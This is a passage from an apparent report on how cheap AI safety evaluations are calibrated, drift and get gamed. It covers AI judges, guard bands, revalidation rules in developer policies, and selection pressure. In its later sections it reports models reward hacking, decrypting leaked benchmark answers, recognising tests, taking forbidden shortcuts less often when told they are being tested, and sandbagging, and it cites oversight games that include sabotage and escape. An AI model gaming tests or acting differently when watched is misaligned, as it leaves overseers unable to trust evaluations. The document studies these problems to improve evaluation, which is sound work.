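One of the 25-question tests that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built had a correlation of 0.83 with the full benchmark. If the full benchmark had a correlation of 0.8 with safety in real use (nobody has measured this), the short test's correlation with safety could be as low as 0.33. It would probably be higher, because the short test's questions come from the full benchmark and it has no obvious way to go wrong in the opposite direction, but the short test's correlation with the benchmark can't establish that.

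AI judges sometimes agree with one another much more than with people. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined how well AI models give emotional support. Five judges from different model families reached a correlation of about 0.84 as an ensemble. On a separate set of human conversations, the judges' correlation with human ratings was about 0.40, or 0.15 by a measure that handles tied ratings better. A new judge could correlate with the ensemble at 0.84 and still have no positive correlation with human ratings.

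The human ratings may be partly to blame, because people's ratings of such conversations correlate at only about 0.45. Huang and colleagues therefore validate their judges without a human reference. That may be reasonable for emotional support, where people want different things, but it would be harder to defend for instructions on making a toxic chemical, which either work or don't.

### Fifteen directories and thirty-nine more

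*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a real delegation chain for judging code quality. Senior engineers scored 15 directories of code on a five-point scale and settled their disagreements by consensus. Wahi then tuned an AI model until its scores were within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average, and used it to score another 39 directories. Finally, he compared AI judges' scores with those for all 54 directories.

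With instructions tuned on a subset of 15 directories, one judge gave exactly the same score as the engineers 80% of the time. With the same instructions, it matched the labels on only 51.9% of all 54 directories. If the subset was the same 15 that the engineers scored, the judge matched 12 of those and 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

Wahi attributes the drop to tuning the judge too closely to a small set. That probably explains much of the drop, but a model labelled the other 39 directories, and some of its labels may be wrong. The labelling model's error of 0.3 points was measured on the same directories Wahi used to tune it, so its error may be larger on new ones, as the judge's was. The 39 directories may also be harder to score. Engineers would have to score some of the 39 themselves to separate these explanations.

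The rule for adding disagreements also works for average distances between scores, so we can estimate how much the missing scores matter. The best judge differed from the labels by 0.57 points on average. If the labelling model's error stayed at 0.3 on the 39 directories, the labels as a whole would differ by about 0.22 points on average from the scores engineers would have given. The judge's average distance from the engineers' scores could then be between 0.35 and 0.79 points.

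Wahi revised the judge's instructions over six rounds. Rewriting the scoring rules made almost no difference, but asking the judge to give its reasons before its score reduced the average distance from 0.72 to 0.57 points. This 0.15-point gain is smaller than the possible error in the labels, so part of it may show only that the judge had become more like the labelling model.

Wahi found that the judges were too generous to code that looked tidy. One judge gave 4 out of 5 for robustness to a program that never released the memory it used, while an expert gave it 1. All the judges in the study came from one model family. If the labelling model has the same weakness, its labels will favour generous judges on 39 of the 54 directories.

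Wahi discloses where the labels came from and calls the arrangement an example of the problem he is writing about. But elsewhere the paper describes the improvement on all 54 directories as better agreement with human experts. This description omits the model in the middle of the chain, much as calibration laboratories come to treat their reference weights as exact.

### Errors that AI models share

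If AI judges made their mistakes independently, a developer could reduce them by taking a majority vote. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how far this is from being true. Among ten AI judges, the average correlation between one judge's errors and another's was 0.21. That sounds low, but the number of independent judges that n correlated ones are worth is:

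n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Ten judges with a correlation of 0.21 are equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. A hundred would be equivalent to only 4.6, and no number of them could be equivalent to more than 4.8. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another until the researchers allowed for the judges' shared errors.

Better models may make the problem worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. This happened more often when the models were accurate, came from the same developer or had the same basic architecture. Part of this may be harmless, because some wrong answers are nearly right and good models may tend to choose those.

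Buying judges from different companies doesn't guarantee independence either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of AI judge. The two kinds agreed with each other more than with the reference labels, and the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, so passing items from one kind to the other gained little. The researchers couldn't tell whether the judges had learned the same habits in training, were all applying the rubric too literally, or were missing conventions the human raters never wrote down. In the last case, a clearer rubric would help more than another judge.

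Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, modelled chains in which a trusted AI model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. To estimate the chance of success at each step, they had models play four games in which an overseer tries to catch or resist an opponent. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. When the final model was 400 points stronger than the first overseer on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess, the estimated chance was 51.7% for judging a debate (where guessing gives 50%), 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for spotting sabotaged code and 9.4% for a simulated escape. Adding steps makes each gap smaller, which sometimes helps. By their formula, if a game favours the overseer by 800 points between equally capable players, going from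 one step to two raises the chance of success from 91% to 94%. If the game favours neither side, it lowers the chance from 9% to 6%. The researchers calculated these figures from single-step games and did not run a whole chain, so they don't know whether failures at different steps are related.

### Checking every level against the top

The simplest remedy is to test the script directly against the panel instead of through the judge. The developer has saved the panel's 500 conversations and verdicts, so it can run the script on them in minutes without new work from the toxicologists. If the script catches 73 of the 100 violations, the developer can estimate its sensitivity against the panel at between about 64% and 81%. This estimate already includes any errors the script shares with the judge, so the developer doesn't have to assume that the two make errors independently.

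Direct checks work only if the saved conversations resemble the ones the script will be used on. The set also becomes less useful with repeated testing. Each time engineers adjust the script and test it on the same 500 conversations, they risk fitting it to that set, as Wahi did with 15 directories. The developer should therefore withhold some of the panel's verdicts from the people who tune the lower levels.

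A direct check costs far more when the reference is a laboratory trial. Hong and colleagues' trial measured a success rate for a group of people and did not grade individual answers, so a developer would need a trial for each of several models to check a script against such results. The sensible compromise is probably a chain with very few links, with most of the money spent on the comparison with the trial.

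### Using independent methods

A developer can also give the same outputs to two graders that go wrong for different reasons, and send an output to the panel if either grader flags it. If each grader misses 10% of violations and their misses are independent, both will miss only 1%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.21, both will miss 2.9%. This is still much better than 10%, but nearly three times the rate expected if the misses were independent. False alarms increase from 5% to almost 10% if the graders' false alarms are independent.

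Running one judge repeatedly is a poor substitute for using a different one. In Huang and colleagues' data, the noise between judges was about 15 times as large as the noise between two runs of the same judge, so repeated runs can give a very stable score even when another judge would give a different one.

Methods that have little in common, such as a software test and a human reviewer, should do better than two different language models. The developer still has to measure how often both methods fail on the same item, which requires items with trusted verdicts. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small trusted set to find the shared mistakes and choose a voting method before applying it to new data. If the graders disagree, only the reference can show which one is right.

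### Moving the pass mark

Some uncertainty will remain, and the developer can allow for it in the release decision. If an estimate falls exactly on a limit, the true value has about a 50% chance of being on the wrong side. The JCGM's guide to pass or fail decisions (2012) describes how to reduce this risk with a guard band, a gap between the official limit and the pass mark. A common gap is two standard uncertainties. If the errors follow a bell curve, an item that passes then has at most a 2.3% chance of being over the limit.

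Suppose the limit is 5% violations and each link in the chain adds 1.2 points of uncertainty. The pass mark depends on the number of links and on whether their errors are independent:

| Links | Pass mark if errors are independent | Pass mark if errors are fully shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 0.8% | No model can pass |
| 4 | 0.2% | No model can pass |
| 5 | No model can pass | No model can pass |

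A model with a true rate of 1.5% is well within the limit but would usually fail with three independent links. The developer would have to delay a safe model or pay for a better evaluation. NASA points out a similar cost in calibration, where laboratories repair instruments that were working properly and then recalibrate them more often than necessary.

When wrongly failing something is worse than wrongly passing it, the gap should go on the other side of the limit. In an example from the JCGM, police measure speed with a radar that has an uncertainty of 2%. If the limit is 100 km/h, they can be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding only if the radar reads about 107 km/h or more. A regulator penalising a developer for exceeding a violation limit might need a similar margin above the limit, while a developer deciding whether to release a dangerous model should leave the margin below it.

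A guard band protects only against the uncertainty included in its calculation. Wahi could set one from the labelling model's 0.3-point error, but the band would be too narrow if that error were larger on the 39 directories that no engineer had scored.

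## When does a cheap procedure stay valid after the systems change?

The toxicology judge's error rates come from 500 conversations with models that the developer has since replaced. Four kinds of drift can invalidate a result that depends on those rates. People may ask the new model different questions, the model may commit violations more or less often, its violations may look different from the old ones, or the developer may change the judge.

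### Which correction survives which change

A change in the violation rate does the least harm. If a new model gives dangerous help in 10% of conversations instead of 2%, the judge will flag 13.5% instead of 6.7%. The Rogan-Gladen correction turns 13.5% back into 10%, as long as the judge's sensitivity is still 0.90 and its specificity still 0.95. If the developer had recorded only that the judge overstated the old rate by 4.7 points, and subtracted that from the new result, the estimate would be 8.8%. This is too low because the overstatement shrinks as violations become more common. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference can also become biased if the developer reuses an old calibration set.

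A change in the mix of inputs can make the correction wrong even if the model and the judge stay the same. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 2% of acceptable conversations with students and 14% of those with working chemists, who use more alarming vocabulary. With three students for every chemist, it wrongly flags 5% overall. If the developer then signs up some chemical companies and the two groups become equal in size, that rate rises to 8%. The judge will flag 9.6% of all conversations, and the old correction will give a violation rate of 5.5% when the true rate is still 2%. The developer can avoid this by calculating the judge's error rates separately for each group, but only for groups it recorded.

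Neither method helps if violations start to look different, for instance because the new model spreads dangerous help over several answers. In that case, the panel has to read the new model's own conversations. Training the model against the judge would make such a change much more likely.

If the judge changes, the old error rates no longer apply. This is the easiest problem to fix, because the new judge can quickly score the panel's saved conversations.

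| What changes | Old error rates | Old error rates for each group | Fresh random sample read by the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation rate | Works | Works | Works |
| Mix of inputs | Fails if error rates differ between groups | Works for groups the developer recorded | Works |
| What violations look like | Fails | Fails | Works |
| The judge | Fails until the new judge scores the saved conversations | Fails until the new judge scores the saved conversations | Works if the new judge scores the sample |

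### Drift that the flag rate hides

The worst case is a change that leaves the judge's results looking normal. Suppose violations rise from 2% to 3% of conversations while the judge's sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 0.60. Its specificity stays at 0.95. In 10,000 conversations, the developer would get:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 200 | 300 |
| Violations the judge flags | 180 | 180 |
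| Acceptable conversations it flags | 490 | 485 |
| Total flagged | 670 (6.70%) | 665 (6.65%) |
| Violations it misses | 20 | 120 |

The judge now misses six times as many violations, but the share of conversations it flags has barely changed. The Rogan-Gladen correction with the old error rates gives an estimated violation rate of 1.9%, so the new model looks slightly safer than the last one. The panel wouldn't find the problem by reviewing flagged conversations either, because about 27% of the flags are correct for both models.

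The two changes would cancel this neatly only by coincidence, but they could easily have the same cause. If a model learns to add warnings to dangerous help, the help may get past both the developer's safety training and the judge, so violations rise as the judge's sensitivity falls.

Only new verdicts from the panel can show this, and measuring the judge's sensitivity again takes many of them. To find 100 violations when 2% of conversations contain one, the panel has to read about 5,000 random conversations. At 50 minutes each, that takes about two years of full-time work.

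Checking only whether something has changed takes less work. In the example, violations make up 0.2% of the conversations the judge passes before the change and 1.3% afterwards. If the panel reads 500 passed conversations, it should find about one violation before the change and six after it. A developer who investigates whenever the panel finds four or more has an 88% chance of catching the change and a 2% chance of a false alarm. The flag rate then helps to explain the result. If the judge were still catching 90% of violations, a 1.3% violation rate among passed conversations would mean that 11% of all conversations were violations, and the judge would be flagging about 14% of conversations.

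Even this check takes as many verdicts as correcting one model's result directly, so it saves no verdicts if the developer repeats it for every model. The panel could instead read 100 passed conversations from each new model and keep a running total, but the developer might then release several models before the total gave a clear warning.

### Recalibration intervals, check standards and control charts

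Measuring instruments drift as they wear out, so metrologists give each one a recalibration interval, after which a laboratory must check it against a better standard. A common approach is to start with a short interval, lengthen it if the instrument keeps passing, and shorten it if the instrument fails. The interval then reflects how fast that instrument, or others of its type, has drifted.

Between calibrations, technicians measure a check standard, a stable object whose value they know. They plot the readings on a control chart, a graph with limits that are usually three standard deviations either side of the average. Suppose the bakery's scale normally reads 1,003 g for its 1,000 g weight, with a standard deviation of 1 g. The limits are then 1,000 g and 1,006 g, and a reading of 1,007 g is a reason to call the technician. If the readings follow a bell curve, a scale that hasn't changed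 will give a reading outside the limits about 0.3% of the time.

An AI developer can use saved conversations with known verdicts as its check standard and have the judge score them every week. It can also pin the judge by keeping the exact version and settings that the panel checked. And it can keep some old models available as anchor systems and run them through any new version of a test.

The limits on the chart should come from repeated runs of the judge on the saved violations. These violations are the same every week, so a pinned judge should give nearly the same result each time. If ten runs all flagged between 89 and 91 of 100 violations, a result of 85 would suggest that somebody had changed something. Limits based on fresh samples would not catch this change, because a judge with a true sensitivity of 90% could flag anywhere from about 84 to 96 of 100 fresh violations by chance.

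In *Known Good, Known Bad*, Lavinda (2026) tried a small version of this in chemistry teaching. Lavinda took a set of laboratory results that an instructor had verified, made five versions with deliberate errors, and asked the free version of ChatGPT to evaluate all six. It found three of the five errors, and found the other two after the user claimed, without giving details, that a teaching assistant had seen something wrong. It also raised speculative doubts about the correct results. A control sample therefore needs both correct results, to test for false alarms, and altered ones, to test for misses. But six conversations are far too few to estimate either rate, and the website didn't identify the model, so nobody could repeat the check on the same version.

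Check standards don't detect changes in what is being measured, just as a baker who weighs the same metal weight every week learns nothing about a change in the flour. In the hidden-drift example, the judge would still flag about 90 of the 100 saved violations while missing 40% of the new ones. The developer therefore has to keep adding violations from its latest models, and only the panel can confirm them.

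Automatic drift alarms, which compare new data with old, can warn that the calibration set is out of date. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, tested one on a simulated system that responds to changing demand. They set up the alarm with data from one level of demand, then ran it on fault-free data from three levels. It went off for none of the 15 batches at the original level, but for 15 of 15 and 14 of 15 at the other two. Pooling the results would give a false-alarm rate of 64%, even though the data really had changed at those two levels. Zhu and Chang treat an alarm as a signal to recompute the reference, not as evidence of a fault.

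They also give no score where they have too little fault-free data, which ruled out 17 of their 72 combinations of component and demand level. An AI evaluator could follow the same rule. If the calibration set contains no conversations in Polish, the developer should not report a violation rate for Polish. But recomputing a reference takes almost no effort in a simulation, whereas each alarm about the toxicology judge would take up the panel's time. The alarm would also miss any change in violations that didn't affect the features it monitors.

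### Linking an old test to a new one

Sometimes the developer has to replace the test, perhaps because it has become too easy for current models. To compare old scores with new ones, the developer needs to have run some systems on both versions. METR did this with its time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that a model completes half of the time.

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compares the seven systems scored on both Time Horizon 1.0 and 1.1. Costa plotted the new scores against the old on a scale where each step is a doubling, then fitted a line. If the new version had multiplied every horizon by the same amount, the slope would be 1. The fitted slope was 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.021 to 1.390. At that slope, if one model's horizon was four times another's on the old version, it would be about 5.3 times the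 other's on the new one. The same models would seem to have improved about 20% faster only because METR changed the test.

This could matter a lot for a safety threshold. Suppose the two versions agree for a model with a horizon of one hour, and a developer had promised new safeguards at 16 hours on the old version. The equivalent on the new version would be about 28 hours, though the confidence interval for the slope gives a range of 17 to 47 hours. A developer that kept the limit at 16 hours on the new version would act earlier than it had promised, or too late if the slope were less than 1.

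Seven systems are too few to settle the matter. Costa calculates that a link this small has an 80% chance of detecting that the slope differs from 1 only if the difference is about 25%. Detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 shared systems, assuming the same noise and spread of scores. Fewer might be enough if the evaluator chose them to cover the whole range of old scores. Costa also treats the old scores as exact. Random error in them usually flattens a fitted line, so the true slope could be steeper.

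Another of Costa's comparisons shows how much the answer can depend on the scale. For six systems with scores on both MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, the slope was 0.98 on one common scale for percentages, 1.31 for raw scores and 1.98 for their logarithms. MMLU-Pro also has different questions that require more demanding reasoning, so there may be no single correct conversion.

The cost of running 31 old models through an automated test is mostly computing, if the models are still available. Nobody is going to run 31 laboratory trials like Hong and colleagues'. So when developers redesign their most expensive evaluations, they will usually have to set new thresholds instead of converting the old ones.

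### What should trigger a new expensive evaluation

Anthropic used to have a fairly precise rule for this. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) began with a cheap preliminary assessment, which compared each model with the last one to have had a comprehensive assessment. Either of two conditions triggered a new comprehensive assessment:

- The model did much better on automated tests in risky areas. Anthropic defined this as an improvement equal to at least four times the training compute.
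- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and better methods for drawing out a model's abilities had accumulated. Anthropic used the calendar because it had no way to measure these improvements directly.

The company's Responsible Scaling Officer could also order a comprehensive assessment at any time. Otherwise, the model needed no further testing.

The comprehensive assessment required Anthropic to map out how people might misuse the model, test it without its safety training, show that people with realistic resources couldn't get dangerous help from it, and forecast whether test results would improve before the next round. If a model was only just below a threshold, Anthropic could reassess after less than a fourfold increase, much as a metrologist shortens the calibration interval for an instrument that only just passed.

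The two conditions protected against different failures. The fourfold rule relied on cheap tests to decide when to run the expensive one, so a cheap test that had stopped working might never have triggered it. The six-month rule didn't depend on a score, but its length was a compromise. Anthropic (2026) explains in its history of the policy that the interval was originally three months, and that the company extended it to six to avoid rushed work after once missing it by three days while improving its tests.

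Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Under version 3.4 (Anthropic, 2026), which took effect in July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some internal ones. It also publishes a separate analysis if it releases a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. If it concludes that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, it has 30 days to publish an analysis of that model.

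The new policy keeps a time-based trigger but drops the fourfold rule, and it gives no number for "significantly". When triggered, it requires a written analysis, which must include evidence from evaluations but not necessarily from a new expensive one. Anthropic had some reason to abandon precise rules. In February, it wrote that ruling out one of its thresholds for automated AI research was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

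The drawback is that people can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold that depends on judgment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had also told investors that it might "imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated AI progress. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), thinks it had already met that threshold.

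OpenAI decides whether an earlier evaluation still applies mostly by looking at capability and at changes in how people can use a model. It applies its framework to every new frontier model it plans to release, and to existing models if a change such as releasing the weights or allowing fine-tuning makes the old report inapplicable. But a model that OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or quantizes from a parent it judged to be below a High threshold ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe that its capability has increased significantly. (Distilling means training a model on another model's outputs, and quantizing means storing a model's numbers less precisely so that it takes less computing power to run.)

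The presumption is sensible for quantized models, which are usually slightly worse than their parents. It is weaker for fine-tuned models, since the right data can greatly improve a model's skill in one narrow area. Someone also has to notice the "reason to believe", which probably means running the same cheap tests that might have missed the capability in the parent. The presumption covers less than it did in 2025, since it doesn't apply to models derived from Astra in biology or cybersecurity.

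Even when the presumption holds, it covers only what the model can do. A distilled model with no new abilities may still write in a different style, and the safety judges in *Know Thy Judge* missed far more violations when the style changed. A developer could reasonably skip another biology study for a distilled model but still have the toxicologists check the judge's grading of the model's answers.

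| Policy | Time | Capability | Change in method or use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Six months of accumulated improvements | Equivalent of four times the training compute | Counted in the six months |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | A report every three to six months | "Significantly more capable", in Anthropic's judgment | No separate trigger |
| OpenAI, version 2 | No interval | A plausible chance of crossing a threshold | New features, fine-tuning or release of weights |

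### When the reference runs out of range

All of these triggers depend on still having a good expensive evaluation to run. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has found that its hardest tests can become too easy within months. AISI builds cyber ranges, simulated computer networks for an AI model to attack. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", which simulates a small, weakly defended company. AISI then worked with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

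AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that both models solved the range in every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026), the institute had expected the test to last "a lot longer". The models had some advantages, since AISI had turned off their safeguards, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup mistake gave them extra access at the start.

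How much this matters depends on the claim. Zero Energy is still a good test of whether a model has crossed a threshold at or below that level of skill, and AISI says the result supports OpenAI's decision to rate both models as Critical. A future model that fails the range is probably weaker than Astra. But the range can't be used to rank the two Astra models or measure how much more either could do. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. That shows a success rate of at least 78% on this network, but its chances against a harder one are unknown.

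A saturated reference also can't calibrate a cheap test. Suppose a developer wants to check an automated cybersecurity benchmark against Zero Energy. Sol scores 0% on Zero Energy and both Astra models score 100%, so the comparison could at best show that the benchmark's pass mark lies between Sol's benchmark score and the lower of the two Astra scores. If the next model's benchmark score were much higher than Astra's, nobody could tell whether it was more dangerous or just better at benchmarks. The evaluator would need a harder range, and would have to link it to the old one using models that sometimes succeed and sometimes fail on both, because a model that always solves the old range and never solves the new one shows only that the new one is harder.

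A reference can also fail to detect differences because its tasks are too hard. So few people finished the main tasks in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial that it had little power to detect a difference. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes a recent METR task in which models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff didn't consider any of the evaluations useful. A test like this could register future progress, but it can't rank models that all score zero.

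When human performance is the reference, keeping it in range takes more human time as models improve. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to finish it. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A 27-hour task takes one person more than three working days. If the trend continued for a year, a task at the new horizon would take nearly seven weeks, and METR would need many people to attempt many tasks. Models also usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation, so human performance can no longer serve as the upper end of the scale in those areas.

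Models' answers could go beyond the toxicology panel's knowledge in the same way. If a model described a new route to a toxic chemical that none of the three toxicologists recognised, they would mark the answer as acceptable, and a judge that flagged it would be counted as wrong. New verdicts from the panel will correct for every kind of drift in the first table only while the panel can still recognise dangerous answers.

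### Should a certificate expire with time, capability or a change of method?

A certificate should end as soon as the method changes, because the developer always knows when it has changed the judge, the rubric or the pass mark, and rescoring the saved conversations costs very little.

When models improve quickly, a change in capability is a better trigger for revalidation than a fixed time limit. A six-month certificate issued for Sol in July would still have been in force when GPT-6 Astra appeared in September. But an AI judge can fail on a model that is no more capable than the last one if the model's style or refusal rate has changed. Judges should therefore be revalidated for any new model whose behaviour may differ. A small panel sample should be used each time, and a larger one if the flag rate, refusals or length of answers shift noticeably.

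A procedure can become less valid over time even if the judge is pinned and the model is saved, because the model's users change. They bring new questions and discover better ways to get dangerous help from the same model. OpenAI says it monitors new techniques for drawing out a model's abilities and repeats its evaluations as needed. A fixed date for repeating them has the advantage that it still applies if nobody notices the need.

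It makes sense for the developer to use all three and end the certificate at whichever comes first. The developer could then copy the metrologists and lengthen the interval as the judge builds a good record, but this will take a long time. Suppose the judge's error rates have held for five new models in a row. Even if we treat those models as a random sample of future ones, the chance that the judge fails on the next could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. After ten models, it could be 26%. To show with the same confidence that the chance is below 10%, the judge would have to hold up on 29 models in a row. A calibration laboratory can get this evidence from many scales of the same type, but a developer that keeps replacing its judge has to start again each time.

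## What happens when systems are selected for passing the cheap procedure?

A certificate can lapse because of the test itself, as well as because models change for unrelated reasons. Once a model must pass the toxicology judge to be released, developers will keep whatever passes, including things the panel would reject. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

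Developers can create the pressure by picking the version with the best score, or by training a model on the test or its grader. The model can also create it, because it may recognise a test and behave differently, whether or not anyone intended it to.

### Choosing the best of 100 versions

Suppose a developer trains 100 versions of a model, runs the cheap procedure on each, and releases the one with the best score. Assume that the cheap and true scores both follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that their correlation is 0.8. Then:

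true score = 0.8 × cheap score + error

The error averages zero and is unrelated to the cheap score, so choosing by cheap score does not improve it. The best of 100 draws from a bell curve is about 2.5 standard deviations above average, so the chosen version's expected true score is 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.0. That is much better than a version picked at random, but lower than the chosen version's cheap score of about 2.5.

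Suppose the judge's estimated violation rates and the true rates both average 4% across the 100 versions, each with a standard deviation of 1 point. The winner will have an estimated rate of about 1.5% and a true rate of about 2.0%. If the limit is 1.75%, the developer will probably release a model that exceeds it. A calibration study on randomly chosen versions wouldn't reveal the problem, because the judge's estimates are right on average across all 100.

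The correlation is also lower among the versions a developer would consider releasing. In the top tenth by cheap score, it falls from 0.8 to about 0.48, because those versions have similar cheap scores but their errors vary as much as they do across all versions.

The panel can correct the winner's estimate with a fresh sample, as for any new model. Rerunning the judge on new conversations is cheaper but removes only the error that came from luck with the old ones. A model that won because its writing style hides violations from the judge will do well again on the new conversations.

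### When harder selection makes the model worse

When scores follow bell curves, choosing from more versions always improves the true score of the one chosen a little. Now suppose one version in 1,000 has a quirk the judge can't handle, such as phrasing dangerous help as fiction. These versions get a cheap score of 5, though their true scores are only average. The correlation across all versions would still be about 0.79, and a calibration study of 500 versions would have a 61% chance of including none with the quirk.

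| Versions to choose from | Best cheap score without the quirk | Its true score | Winner's true score if one version in 1,000 has the quirk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 3.1 | 0.0 |

With 10,000 versions, the winner almost certainly has the quirk and is no safer than a version picked at random. Few developers would train that many models, but a training run can easily score that many outputs.

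Gao, Schulman and Hilton found a similar rise and fall in 2023 when they studied reward models, which are AI graders trained on judgements of which of two answers is better. A large reward model supplied the "true" scores, and smaller ones were trained to imitate it. As the researchers optimised answers to score well on an imitation, the true score rose at first, then stalled or fell.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of calibration data to this picture. They prove that if true scores follow a bell curve, the average gain in true score can't be more than roughly:

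σ × √(2 × min(K, log M))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true scores, M is the number of comparisons used to train the grader, and K measures how far optimisation has moved the outputs from the original model's. The full formula also depends on how many of the comparisons are relevant to a given prompt. Choosing the best of 100 answers gives a K of about 3.6 and a limit of 2.7 standard deviations, close to the 2.5 in the first example. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation can raise the cheap score but not this limit.

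More data raises the limit very slowly, by only about 40% when the number of comparisons goes from 600 to 300,000. In experiments over that range, Aouad and colleagues had small reward models choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and the best true score the models reached grew much as the formula predicts. The "true" scores again came from a larger AI model, so nobody has yet tested the formula against human verdicts.

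### Training on the test or its grader

*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model trained with a cheap reward based on surface features of its answers. Over about 15,000 scored outputs, the cheap reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. Training also lengthened the answers until they reached the length limit. A reward based on surface features is easy to exploit, but a developer who saw only the cheap reward would have thought the training was going well.

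Changing the training method doesn't avoid the problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the same pattern in methods that train no separate reward model and in systems that pick the best of several answers.

A model can also get hold of a test's answers. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes this happening on BrowseComp, which tests whether models can find obscure information on the web. Some answers had leaked into academic papers and blog posts, where a model could find them while searching. In some cases, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the test and decrypted its answers.

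Training towards a test can still produce real improvements. After incidents with a model that works on long tasks, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built new tests from its failures. Improving on those tests also made the model safer in production, probably because they closely resembled the situations where it had failed.

### Models that recognise a test

Current models are good at telling tests from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use. Given one of each, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models each did best in their family. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to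 near American levels within months.

OpenAI found an even larger difference on its own data. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own conversations as tests or real use. It labeled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from standard evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real traffic. The evaluations often contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it mislabeled came from users who were informally testing the model or asking for help with school assignments.

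Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar production situations, where an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests, so the tests understated their safety. Telling the agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. A correct description of what the test measured improved the results a lot, and a wrong one made them much worse.

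One newer model did behave differently when told it was being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when an added line said that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the same line reduced the rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used a single task and took a couple of days, so it is weak evidence about the model in general.

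Anthropic looks for the same thing inside its models. Its audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company's report gives neither the size nor the direction of the effect.

More expert grading can't solve this problem. If a model gives dangerous help only when it thinks a real user is asking, the toxicologists and the judge will correctly agree that its test conversations are harmless. At least one outside evaluator has declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

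Models may also sandbag, meaning they hide their abilities. OpenAI plans to respond either by using testing methods that overcome sandbagging or by assuming a cautious upper bound on the model's real ability.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

Car makers faced a fixed test long before AI developers did. To certify a diesel car in the United States, a laboratory runs it on rollers through a standard driving cycle and measures the exhaust. In 2013, the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, wanted to show European governments whether diesels could also be clean on the road. It hired researchers at West Virginia University to drive three cars with measuring equipment on board. According to slides by the university's engine research centre, CAFEE (2019), the cars were a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5, and the funding was about $69,000.

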